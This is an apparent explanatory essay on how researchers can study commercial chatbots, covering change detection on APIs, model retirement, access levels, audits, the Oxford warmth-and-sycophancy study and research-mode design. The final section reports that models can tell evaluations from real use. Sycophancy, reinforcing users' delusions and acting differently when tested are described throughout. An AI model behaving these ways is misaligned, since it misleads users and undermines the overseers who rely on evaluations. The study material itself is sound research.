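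5. Pool the samples, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate *S* for each split. If very few random splits produce an *S* as large as the real one, something other than ordinary fluctuation has probably changed.

For example, if two tokens averaged −0.50 and −1.20 in June and −0.80 and −1.00 in July, the differences are 0.30 and 0.20 and *S* is 0.25. The random splits show how much the numbers usually fluctuate, and therefore whether 0.25 is large.

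In experiments with deliberately altered models, the method could detect a single step of further training. An hourly check at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, against $146 and $332 for the two older methods in the comparison.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They had no list of true changes to compare with, so they set a strict threshold that required *S* to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

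The published weights of an open model don't change, but a company that hosts a copy can store the numbers less precisely to save money, or update its software and hardware. Most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, so the raw count of changes exaggerates the contrast with closed models, but the rates still differ. OpenAI's and xAI's endpoints had one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of monitoring. The other eight providers, most of which host open-weight models, had 36 in 33.1 years, about ten times the rate. OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024, had none.

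No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for model changes that needs only the text of the reply. The team developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most likely token, so the same prompt normally gets the same first word every time. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding or other traffic decides between them. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same word.

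A small change is easier to detect when its effect is large relative to the randomness of the replies. As the temperature approaches zero, this signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero if one reply is clearly the most likely. If the most likely replies are exactly tied, the ratio grows without limit for almost any direction of change.

To use the method, a researcher sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. She samples five of these 50 times each as a reference, then three times each every day. If two tokens are exactly tied, a prompt's three daily samples will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so a single prompt is unreliable. All five prompts will show such agreement on the same day only about once in a thousand days. The team also counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days.

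Over 23 days the method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints. The public change record of Together AI, a hosting company, explains one of these flags. On 29 January 2026 the company began answering requests for one Mistral model with a different, larger one. A researcher who relied on the model name in her code would have been studying the larger model without knowing it.

Two further text-only tests compare an API's replies with the output of a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) checks how each reply ranks among many replies from the copy. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts replies that the copy would have been very unlikely to write. In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests gave this second test at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that used another model for a tenth of its replies. It could therefore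 help detect a router that diverts only some messages. But both tests need the weights of the model that the provider claims to serve, so outsiders can't use them on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

All of these methods detect that something differs, but they don't identify what. New safety training and a routine server upgrade can set off the same alarm. In one case that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text of the tokens had changed, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens into words. An alarm also doesn't show whether the model has become more flattering or less willing to correct itself, so it is best treated as a reason to rerun a fixed set of conversations.

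The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. A one-letter prompt won't trigger a classifier that looks for signs of distress, so a company could change that classifier without the test detecting it. The tests also monitor the API rather than the app, which may have a different system prompt. They may not work on the newest models either. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities and doesn't let users set the temperature, which rules out the first method and the zero-temperature setting that the second relies on.

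### Snapshots and change records

A fixed snapshot would let Rust use the same trained model in June to repeat what he did in April. It would also let a researcher run an old version and a new one side by side to see whether an apparent change is more than chance. While Microsoft offered both dated versions of GPT-5's chat model, anyone with access could have tried the 14 opening messages on each. That would have been a much cleaner test of the August-to-October reversal than two runs through an alias.

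But a model snapshot doesn't keep the app's system prompt, memory or router constant. Kirgis and colleagues ask for endpoints that reproduce the app as closely as possible. Researchers who study the live product also need a dated record of changes to each of these components.

OpenAI has part of such a record. Its *Chat Latest* describes a newer alias whose underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated", and OpenAI dates its 2026 updates to 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A psychologist whose three-month study began on 1 June could divide her transcripts at the first two dates and check whether the chatbot responded differently to correction after either one. Without the dates, she might attribute a sudden change to her participants. But the entries don't describe any change in behaviour, so she would not know what to look for.

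The alias also changed in August, from the latest "Instant" model used in ChatGPT, which it had meant in June, to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that free users got a different default model on the same day, so results from the alias no longer described the model those users received. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also came to cover two models, an August version in ChatGPT and the July version that remained in ChatGPT Work and in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

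The entry for 25 September is better. In it, OpenAI reported that it had fixed an error in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, described which tasks would improve, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. An equally specific note about when a chatbot starts to suggest outside help could be very useful to a psychologist.

Even a conscientious company can record only the changes it knows about. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Outside tests therefore complement company records.

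### When the model is gone

Companies eventually withdraw their snapshots. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, which include the chat versions closest to what people use in the app. It may give as little as two weeks' notice for previews, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Microsoft warns that it retires some models without first closing them to new customers.

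GPT-5's original snapshot will shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. The remaining GPT-4o snapshots in the API will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the GPT-4o shutdown, half its stated minimum for generally available models. Developers can sometimes keep using a model after its shutdown by negotiating dedicated capacity with the sales team.

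Models also leave the app and the API at different times. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reports that OpenAI removed all older models from ChatGPT at once in August 2025 but kept them in the API. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. According to AI CERTs, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and the last business customers lost access on 3 April. Since then, researchers have been able to query versions of GPT-4o through the API that are no longer available in the app.

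Retiring a model doesn't make earlier findings about it false. Other researchers can regrade the transcripts and run the same conversations on a newer model to see whether the findings still hold. But if the newer model behaves differently, they can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or the first team made a mistake. They also can't go back to turn 2 of an old conversation, change what the user said, and see how the retired model would have responded.

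The Princeton audit is already in this position. According to AI CERTs, OpenAI disabled the audit's GPT-4o endpoint around 17 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* later described the audit's other endpoint as pointing to the snapshot "previously used in ChatGPT", so that endpoint had stopped following the app. An OpenAI email posted as *Deprecation notice* scheduled the endpoint's shutdown for 23 July, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* includes a May 2026 notice for two of the endpoint's successors. The GPT-5 snapshot that served as the audit's AI judge shuts down in December. Of the four models in the experiment, only Kimi K2, which played the user, will then remain available, because its weights are open and anyone can keep a copy.

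## Levels of access to the model

A fixed snapshot of the model would let a researcher repeat a conversation under the same conditions, but she would still have to guess why the model answered as it did. Deeper access would let her alter the model or look inside it. The kinds of access described here run roughly from what any customer can buy to what only employees have, though a company can grant a later one while refusing an earlier one.

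### From outside the model

Prompting means sending messages to the model and reading its replies, preferably through an API. A user's transcript shows only what happened once, but with prompting a researcher can replay the conversation about the sister, add the detail about her old number at turn 12, and see whether the chatbot corrects itself.

A researcher who can only send prompts can't tell whether the chatbot accepted the man's story because of the company's standing instructions. To find out, she needs to control the system prompt, so she can run the same twenty turns with and without a line telling the model to be supportive. This access usually includes control of sampling settings such as temperature, which she can vary to learn whether a reply is typical of the model or due to chance.

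Token probabilities show how likely the model was to reply differently. Suppose it would open its reply at turn 2 with a question about the sister once in 500 runs. A hundred runs would miss this about 82% of the time, whereas the probabilities of the first few tokens might show it at once. She can also copy the conversation after each turn, ask the copy whether the sister is angry, and record the probability of "yes". If it rose from 0.6 at turn 2 to 0.95 at turn 20, she would have measured how the model came to treat a guess as a fact. She would not see this change from a single "yes" at each turn, and estimating it from repeated runs would take many more queries.

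Some systems also let a researcher write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue it. If the chatbot never corrects itself, the researcher can see from the probabilities that it seldom begins a correction, but not what it would do after beginning one. She could open its reply at turn 12 with "I may have been wrong about why she" and see what follows. If the model goes on to revise the story, it can correct itself but rarely starts to. If it returns to the will within a sentence or two, it has trouble carrying a correction through as well as starting one.

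### Fine-tuning and the Oxford study of warmth

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples that the researcher chooses. She can use it to change one trait and see what else changes. For instance, warm chatbots may flatter more, but comparing a warm product with a cool one can't show that warmth is the cause, because the two will differ in many other ways.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) got round this by making the warm models themselves. The team, at the Oxford Internet Institute, took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models and rewrote every model reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They then trained five models on the new replies. Four were open-weight models (two sizes of Llama, one Mistral and one Qwen), and the fifth was GPT-4o, which they trained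 through OpenAI's fine-tuning API without access to the weights. *Nature* published the study in 2026, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers used an older model, GPT-2, to compare how likely each reply would be after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said". Warmth rose fastest during the first two passes through the examples, so they tested the models from that point.

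The team asked each warm model and its original the same questions, all with checkable answers. The warm models made more errors on every test. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages, presumably for the worst combinations of model and condition.

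The team then added a sentence or two to the questions to express a user's feeling, attitude to the model or false belief. In one example, the user asks for the capital of France and suggests London.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 to 7.4, depending on the analysis |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
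| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The result for sadness is the most striking, because anger and happiness made no significant difference. Warm models made about 7 points more errors when the user offered no belief, and 11 points more when the user stated a false one. Ibrahim and colleagues treat the 11 points as evidence of sycophancy, but the difference of about 4 points is a better estimate of how much more readily the warm models gave in.

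Several checks support warmth as the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. For the most persuasive check, the team retrained two of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so training on those conversations did not in itself make a model unreliable.

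The team also tried to produce the same effect with a system prompt asking for warmth. Errors rose again, by as much as 14 points in one model when the user held a false belief, but the increase was less consistent than with fine-tuning. A researcher without access to fine-tuning could therefore have found the effect, but with weaker evidence.

The study tested answers to single questions, so it doesn't show what warmth does over twenty turns. Oxford also trained the warm models itself, and a company that trains for warmth might avoid some of the loss by rewarding accuracy at the same time. But the pairs of models would suit a study of conversation well. A researcher could run the exchange about the sister on each warm model and its original, and count how many turns each takes to question the man's story.

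### Versions the company keeps back

Fine-tuning can add a habit, but it can't show where an existing habit came from, because it starts from a model that the company has already shaped. To investigate that, a researcher needs the base model, the version from before post-training. She could give it the first eleven turns about the sister as a script to continue. If it also writes replies that accept the quarrel, post-training isn't the only source of the habit. The comparison is loose because a base model continues whatever text it receives, and may be as likely to write the man's next message as the chatbot's.

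A researcher comparing two versions of a model would also need to know that they have the same base model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) cites a team that wanted to measure the effect of training models to follow instructions. The team left a pair of OpenAI model families out of one experiment because it couldn't tell whether they had the same base.

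Companies also make helpful-only versions, which they train to assist the user but not to refuse. These can show what a working assistant would say without its training in caution, which a base model can't because it hasn't been trained as an assistant. Suppose the ordinary model turns vague when the man says he has hardly slept since the quarrel and thinks his sister is sending him signs. If the helpful-only version answers specifically, the training in caution probably caused the vagueness. This would directly test Rust's complaint about safe vagueness. The helpful-only version would be less useful for studying flattery, which may come from the training in helpfulness that it keeps. It would also answer requests that the company has good reason to refuse.

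### Inside the model

Activations are the numbers that a model computes while it processes a conversation. Researchers who can read them can ask whether the model retains information that its replies leave out. In the case of the sister, they might proceed as follows:

1. Collect conversations in which someone's motive is known, and others in which the user has only guessed it.
2. Train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart from the activations alone.
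3. Apply the probe at turn 20, when the model writes the letter. If it still classifies the quarrel as a guess, the model may have kept the distinction and failed to express it.
4. Copy activations into this conversation from a parallel one in which the man learned of his sister's new number. If the letter changes, those activations help to determine whether the model states the quarrel as fact.

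The fourth step matters because a probe can detect something that merely accompanies a guess, such as the user's hesitant wording. As Bucknall and Trager point out, a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations, so a company could run this experiment for her on its own computers. In 2023, one of their interviewees was fairly confident that no method of this kind was yet developed enough to support confident claims about safety.

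Someone who holds the weights can do all of this herself, and the company can't take the model away, so it remains available for later studies. For example, if a study in 2026 finds that a model drops its corrections after ten turns, a team with the weights can test the same model in 2031 with longer conversations and different users.

A researcher who has the weights still needs the training records and access to staff to learn how the company produced them. Another interviewee described seeing a worrying behaviour and being unable to tell whether the model had copied it from its training data or had generalised from something else. Bucknall and Trager also describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human ratings, then learned after publishing that the model had never had that training. Access to the records would have prevented the mistake. Staff can add what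 the records omit, such as why they introduced a reward or what they hoped an update would do, although they may have reasons to present their decisions favourably.

### Three schemes for sorting access

To find out what access researchers need, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into five categories: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting the model's internals, modifying them, and "meta", which covers training data, related models and information about how the company built the model.

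In their review, 26 of 37 papers from companies relied on models to which the researchers had internal access, compared with 1 of 18 from universities. A later essay, *Model access for third-parties*, calls this difference a "model access gap" and warns that it may widen. A review of published papers misses the studies that researchers gave up, so the interviews are a useful supplement. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said that access had decided which projects they took on.

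The levels proposed by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, have a narrower purpose. They are for outside evaluators who test, before release, whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels:

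- AL1 provides prompting, helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch safety classifiers off. It also includes the system prompt and at least 20 working days.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, sampling control, token probabilities and the classifiers' responses.
- AL3 adds activations, detailed information about training data, direct access to the classifiers and more than 20 working days.

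They think companies could offer AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried access like AL3 on a closed model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit deserves. Higher levels require more access. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months, gather most of their evidence directly and confirm that the system they are testing is the one the company has deployed. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second.

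Their paper also lists the kinds of access an auditor might need, but does not assign them to levels. Comparing the list with the other two schemes shows what each group had in mind.

| Kind of access | Five-part taxonomy (2023) | AL1–AL3 (2026) | Auditing list (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | AL1 | Yes |
| Reading the system prompt | No | AL1 | Yes |
| Sampling settings, token probabilities | Yes | AL2 | Yes |
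| Writing the start of a reply | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | AL2 | Yes |
| Versions from earlier in training | Yes | AL1 | Yes |
| Helpful-only version | Not by name | AL1 | Yes |
| Activations | Yes | AL3 | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information about training data | Yes | AL1 in outline, AL3 in detail | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | No | No | Yes |
| Safety classifiers | No | AL1 to switch off, AL2 to see their responses | Versions with and without safeguards |
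| Router | No | No | Yes |
| Memory carried between conversations | No | No | No |

Researchers use the same terms for different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as part of "black-box" access, the shallowest kind, while Brundage and colleagues place it under "grey-box". The definition of "white-box" access in the auditing paper includes the weights, but the definition at AL3 does not. A researcher offered grey-box access would have to ask what it included. RUSI, the British defence and security think tank, recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that everyone adopt one set of terms.

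### What fits the study of conversation

Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build a "research API" that would identify the model clearly, keep old versions available, return token probabilities, and allow fine-tuning and comparison with related models. They left out activations and weights because they considered them too sensitive and useful mainly for methods still at an early stage. Most of these features would suit a psychologist, and Rust requested two of them more than two years later. But the proposal doesn't cover the layers around the model.

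The classifiers' responses at AL2 would probably help her more than anything else in the AL levels. They would show which messages in a conversation about delusion had set off a safety filter, and so which of the model's replies she should treat with suspicion. The rest reflects Charnock and colleagues' question of whether a model can do something dangerous at all. Evaluators asking this are right to switch the safeguards off and try hard to provoke the behaviour, but someone who wants to know how often a chatbot confirms ordinary people's false beliefs has to leave the safeguards on and avoid provoking anything.

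Twenty working days of access before release is too short for a study of dependence, which may take months to develop, and there are no ordinary users to observe until the model is released. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also change between the evaluation and the launch, and that evaluators have often had much less time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

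Of the three schemes, *Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to covering the product. It is the only one that lists the router, and it distinguishes the deployed version, which has every safeguard in place, from versions with few safeguards. Its second level includes a check that the system being tested is the deployed one, which the Princeton team lacked. Brundage and colleagues also include emotional dependence and AI-induced psychosis among the risks that auditors should cover. But auditors judge a company's safety practices and may have to keep much of the evidence confidential, whereas scientists have to publish enough for others to repeat their work. Few psychology departments could pay $300,000 for one study.

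The auditing paper describes several practical obstacles. Deep access can expose trade secrets and security-sensitive material to leaks or theft. Privacy law limits who may see some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals, such as doctoral students on visas, from seeing certain technical information. A company that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. Engineers are developing secure computing environments that would protect both companies and auditors, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system only on small models outside production. Auditors also need computing power, generous rate limits and help from the company's staff, and they may not know what the company has withheld.

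Most of these obstacles are smaller for researchers who study conversation, because they can do much of their work without weights or training data. The exception is that the company can see their tests, since the scripted conversations run on its computers. If those conversations are in the next model's training data, a better score will show only that the model was trained on them.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

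Researchers who can't get deep access to ChatGPT can get nearly all of that access with an open-weight model. Without asking anyone's permission, they can write the system prompt, read token probabilities, write the opening words of the model's replies, fine-tune the model and examine its activations. They can also download the base version of some models, but training records are usually missing. They can build a memory feature or a router around the model and test each separately, which no outsider can do with a commercial product.

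In 2023, open models were a poor substitute for closed ones. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that the open models they could run lacked abilities they wanted to study, and the largest were expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Open models have improved much since then. Kimi K2 was capable enough to play the user's role for twenty turns in the Princeton audit. The largest still need hardware that a psychology department is unlikely to own.

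Open models are good for finding out whether one thing can cause another. The Oxford study would have been nearly as convincing with its four open-weight models alone. But open models can't show how often ChatGPT reinforces a delusion, because that depends on OpenAI's training and on the layers around the model. Ibrahim and colleagues could say their result extended to a commercial model only because OpenAI let them fine-tune one. Researchers need at least some access to a commercial system to find out whether an open model is a fair substitute for it.

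### Small analogues of commercial models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a closer substitute in *Position*. All four work at one AI company, Martian. They want the law to require any company that releases a leading model to publish a small "analog" of it, which anyone could download, one to three months later. The company would train the analog on the same data, then train it further to imitate the large model's outputs. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as the original, which should make it too weak to compete commercially.

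They estimate the cost of an analogue with 8 billion weights at $92,759, or about 0.1% of what the large model cost to train. This looks too low for what they propose. They cite a rule that training cost rises in proportion to size if the data stay the same. An analogue between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's size would then need the same share of its computing, which is 5 to 50 times their estimate. Sharing the large model's data and software would save staff time but not much computing. The company could stay within the estimate by training the analogue on far less data, but the analogue might then resemble the large model less.

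The proposal rests on evidence that what researchers learn from small models carries over to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers found a steering vector that suppressed a planted harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion weights. After they translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, the behaviour fell from nearly 100% of trials to under 5%. The same method worked for other behaviours, including sycophancy. In another experiment, vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights worked in a model with 8 billion.

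In these experiments the larger model was at most about eight times the size of the smaller. The original would be 20 times the size of an analogue at 5% and 200 times the size of one at 0.5%, so the tests don't cover the range the policy needs. They also show only that a tool for changing behaviour works in both models, not that the two behave alike without it. A small model might repeat the man's story because it lost track of what he said at turn 2, while the large one kept track of it and repeated the story to flatter him. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

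An analogue could still be more useful to a psychologist than an unrelated open model, because it would share the original's data and imitate its replies. She could check how similar the two are by running the same few hundred conversations on both. If they gave in to pressure at similar rates and at similar points, she could look for the cause in the analogue's activations, work out what change in wording should prevent this behavior, and try that wording on the commercial model through the API. But like an open-weight model, the analogue would lack the company's memory, router and classifiers.

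## What a research mode would have to provide

To study a company's memory, router and classifiers, a researcher needs them in place and some way of telling what each one did. Rust asked for research modes in which interesting behaviour would not end up "silently rounded off". A company could end the silence by reporting every change its product makes to a reply, but the behaviour would still be rounded off unless the company stopped making those changes.

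### Disclosing the layers or removing them

Disclosed-intervention access would give a researcher the product as the public gets it, with a record of every layer that acted on each reply. Reduced-safeguard access would give her a model with some or all of the safety layers switched off. Neither term is in general use, and Rust's request could be for either kind of access.

At turn 8, the router diverted the message to the more careful model. With disclosed-intervention access, the researcher can see this in the log. She can report what users receive and which model wrote it, but not what the usual model would have written. With reduced-safeguard access, she can turn the router off, send the message again and see that the usual model keeps discussing the will, although no user received that reply.

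Both answers are useful. In the invented study of emotional conversations, a clinician who wants to know what her patients encounter in the app needs the 1.2% figure observed with the router, while a company that builds on the same model without the router needs the 6% figure.

Reduced-safeguard access suits studies that use simulated users or replayed transcripts. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let a psychologist have distressed volunteers use a chatbot without safeguards for three months, so studies of dependence would have to use the product as deployed. Any caution the model learned in training would also remain after the safeguard layers were switched off, and only a helpful-only version of the model would lack it.

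Companies can already run similar models behind different safeguards. OpenAI, for example, lists an alias called Daybreak Blue for general-purpose models with safeguards set for defensive cybersecurity work. This alias would not help a psychologist, but it makes a variant for other research look feasible.

### The parts of a specification

Researchers have already asked for most of what a research mode would need, though in separate proposals with different purposes.

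**Fixed versions.** Bucknall and Trager ask companies to keep old models available. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed the policies of six developers and extended the request to filters and moderation systems, which can change quickly. They cite image generators from OpenAI and Google that added words to users' prompts to make the people in the pictures more diverse. A dated model snapshot would not have revealed the added words.

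**A log for every reply.** Because of cases like that, the log has to include the text that reached the model and the name of the model that answered. Charnock and colleagues' deepest level of access would add the thresholds at which filters act. With these and the classifiers' responses, a researcher could see that the man's message at turn 7 fell just below the threshold and the one at turn 8 just above it. She would then know that a small change in his wording caused the sudden change of tone. A study of whole conversations needs this information for every reply, because one unrecorded switch affects everything after it.

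Rust wants to tell the effects of the layers apart. Brundage and colleagues list versions with and without safeguards, but comparing those shows only the safeguards' combined effect. To find out which safeguard mattered, a researcher has to be able to switch each one on and off separately.

**A researcher must be able to set and reset the model's memory.** *LLM Spirals of Delusion* suggests that memory may contribute to delusions but could not test this. A research mode would let a researcher load the same notes before each conversation and delete whatever the conversation added afterward, so that the tenth run doesn't begin with traces of the first nine.

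**A research mode would need an endpoint that matches the app.** The same team asked for this and gave the router as an example of something nobody outside OpenAI can test at scale. The endpoint should also match settings that are easy to overlook, such as the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. One version of OpenAI's page for its chat-latest alias lists a window of 400,000 tokens, and another lists 128,000. In a very long conversation, that difference could determine whether the model still has the first turns.

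**Stable rate limits.** Harrington and Vermeulen ask for rate limits high enough for automated tests and support that lasts long enough for monitoring. In the app, reaching a limit can also change the model. In March 2026, OpenAI made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance. A researcher who runs twenty long conversations in an afternoon would probably reach that limit well before an ordinary user, and her later turns would come from the smaller model.

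**Notice before changes.** Rust asks for records of changes. Advance notice would also let a researcher run her conversations on the old version while it still exists. The notice companies give varies. In 2026 OpenAI announced six months ahead that it would remove several image models from its API, but gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. Notices can also be ambiguous. A reply to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* points out that the notice listed the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it, so customers couldn't tell whether the snapshot would close too.

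OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic already offer parts of this:

| Feature | On offer in October 2026 | Apparently still lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Dated model snapshots in the API | Fixed versions of the app's prompt, filters and router |
| Log for every reply | Anthropic's labels on fallback replies and reasons for API refusals | Classifier scores, thresholds and the full text sent to the model |
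| Separate switches | Control of the system prompt in the API; Anthropic's option to pause instead of switching models | Switches for the app's own layers |
| Memory | Temporary chats in ChatGPT, which start without it | A way to load chosen notes and restore them after each run |
| Faithful endpoint | An alias for the latest model that paying ChatGPT users get | The app's prompt, memory and router |
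| Stable rate limits | Ordinary API limits | A guaranteed allowance for the length of a study |
| Notice before changes | Advance notice of shutdowns; dated entries for alias updates | Advance notice of alias updates |

Other companies may offer more. Most of the gaps concern the layers around the model, and some look fairly easy to fill. A product has to compute a classifier's score and choose a model before it can act on either, so providing a log would mostly mean saving and releasing that information.

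### Finding the layer that flatters

Suppose a company lets a researcher turn the system prompt, memory and router on or off separately. Testing every combination, which statisticians call a factorial design, takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. If she runs each of the Princeton audit's 14 opening messages five times in every condition, she has 8 × 14 × 5 = 560 conversations, ten times as many as the audit. At 20 turns each, they contain 11,200 replies.

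The researcher first has to define what "off" means for each layer. With the system prompt off, the model might receive no standing instructions. With memory on, every opening message comes with the same prepared notes, such as a note that the user explained his theory last week. With the router off, the default model answers everything. The layers may not be fully separable, because a company could put the instructions for using memory in the system prompt, and the researcher would have to keep those lines in both conditions.

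She keeps the model version fixed and has the same open-weight model play the user throughout. She also shuffles the order of the conversations, so that an unannounced update in the second week would affect all eight conditions about equally. Graders who don't know the condition then count how many of the 20 replies flatter the user. These are invented averages:

| System prompt | Memory | Router off | Router on |
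|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 6 | 5 |
| On | Off | 4 | 3 |
| Off | On | 10 | 5 |
| On | On | 8 | 3 |

To find the effect of a layer, she averages the four conditions with it on and subtracts the average of the four with it off. For the system prompt this gives 4.5 − 6.5 = −2, so the prompt removes two flattering replies per conversation. The router removes three and memory adds two. Every conversation counts towards all three estimates, whereas three separate experiments, each with 280 conversations with the layer on and 280 with it off, would need 1,680.

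Memory adds four flattering replies when the router is off and none when it is on. The average for memory hides this interaction, in which the effect of one layer depends on another. Perhaps the notes lead the model to praise the user's theory, but also make the conversation look troubled enough for the router to divert it.

The researcher would miss this if she started from the full product and switched off one layer at a time. Without memory, the product still gives 3 flattering replies, so she would conclude that memory has no effect on flattery. If she started from the bare model and added each layer by itself, she would find changes of −2, +4 and −1. From their sum, she would expect 7 flattering replies from the full product, but it gives 3.

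Interactions take more data to measure than the effects of single layers. Suppose the number of flattering replies has a standard deviation of 4 across repeated conversations with the same opening. The 95% interval for a layer's effect is then about 0.7 replies either way, while the interval for the interaction between memory and the router is about 1.3. Both intervals apply only to these 14 openings. If a layer's effect also varies between openings, with a standard deviation of 2, its interval for openings in general is about 1.4 either way. She could narrow that interval to about 0.8 with the same 560 conversations by running 70 different openings once in each condition. The five repeats mainly help her learn how much the product varies when nothing has changed.

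The design measures a layer's effect on a whole conversation, including what the user says next. A flattering reply at turn 3 may lead the user to make a bolder claim at turn 4, which draws more flattery. To isolate the effect on a single reply, the researcher can freeze a transcript at turn 7 and generate turn 8 in all eight conditions.

She would still want the log, to see when the router acted. But she shouldn't estimate the router's effect by comparing the conversations it diverted with those it left alone, because it diverts the emotional ones. Comparing conversations with the router on and with it off avoids that problem.

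### Whether the mode matches the public product

Tests run in a research mode show how that mode behaves, which may differ from what the public uses. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might offer a slightly different model through a research API, and they advise anyone testing the safety of a deployed model to use the commercial API or the public interface. They cite no case of a chatbot company doing this, but they point to social media, where data that outsiders collected themselves proved more accurate and up to date than the data that platforms supplied through research APIs.

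The mismatch could arise without bad faith, as it may have with the GPT-4o endpoint in the Princeton audit. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a research API might have to run as a separate service if it needs stronger security. Engineers would then have to keep two systems consistent. A company could also treat researchers differently on purpose, since it knows which accounts belong to them. For example, it might make its router more cautious for those accounts during a study of delusions.

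The advice to use the public interface is right for measuring how often users meet some behaviour. It doesn't help with finding causes, because researchers can't turn layers on or off in the public interface. A study could use ordinary accounts to measure rates and the research mode to investigate causes, provided that the two behave alike when every layer is on.

### Models that recognise a test

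A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, even if the company treats every account the same. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model classified 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use by answering an added question, such as whether the exchange seemed to have "emerged naturally". The researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because models respond differently to the wording.

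Each score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest tested model scored higher than its older ones, and the companies have released stronger models since.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. Many of their test transcripts were short questions and answers, which may be easier to spot as tests than a twenty-turn chat with a simulated user. The models also seem to have relied partly on style. In a separate experiment on real coding sessions, which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would have explained none.

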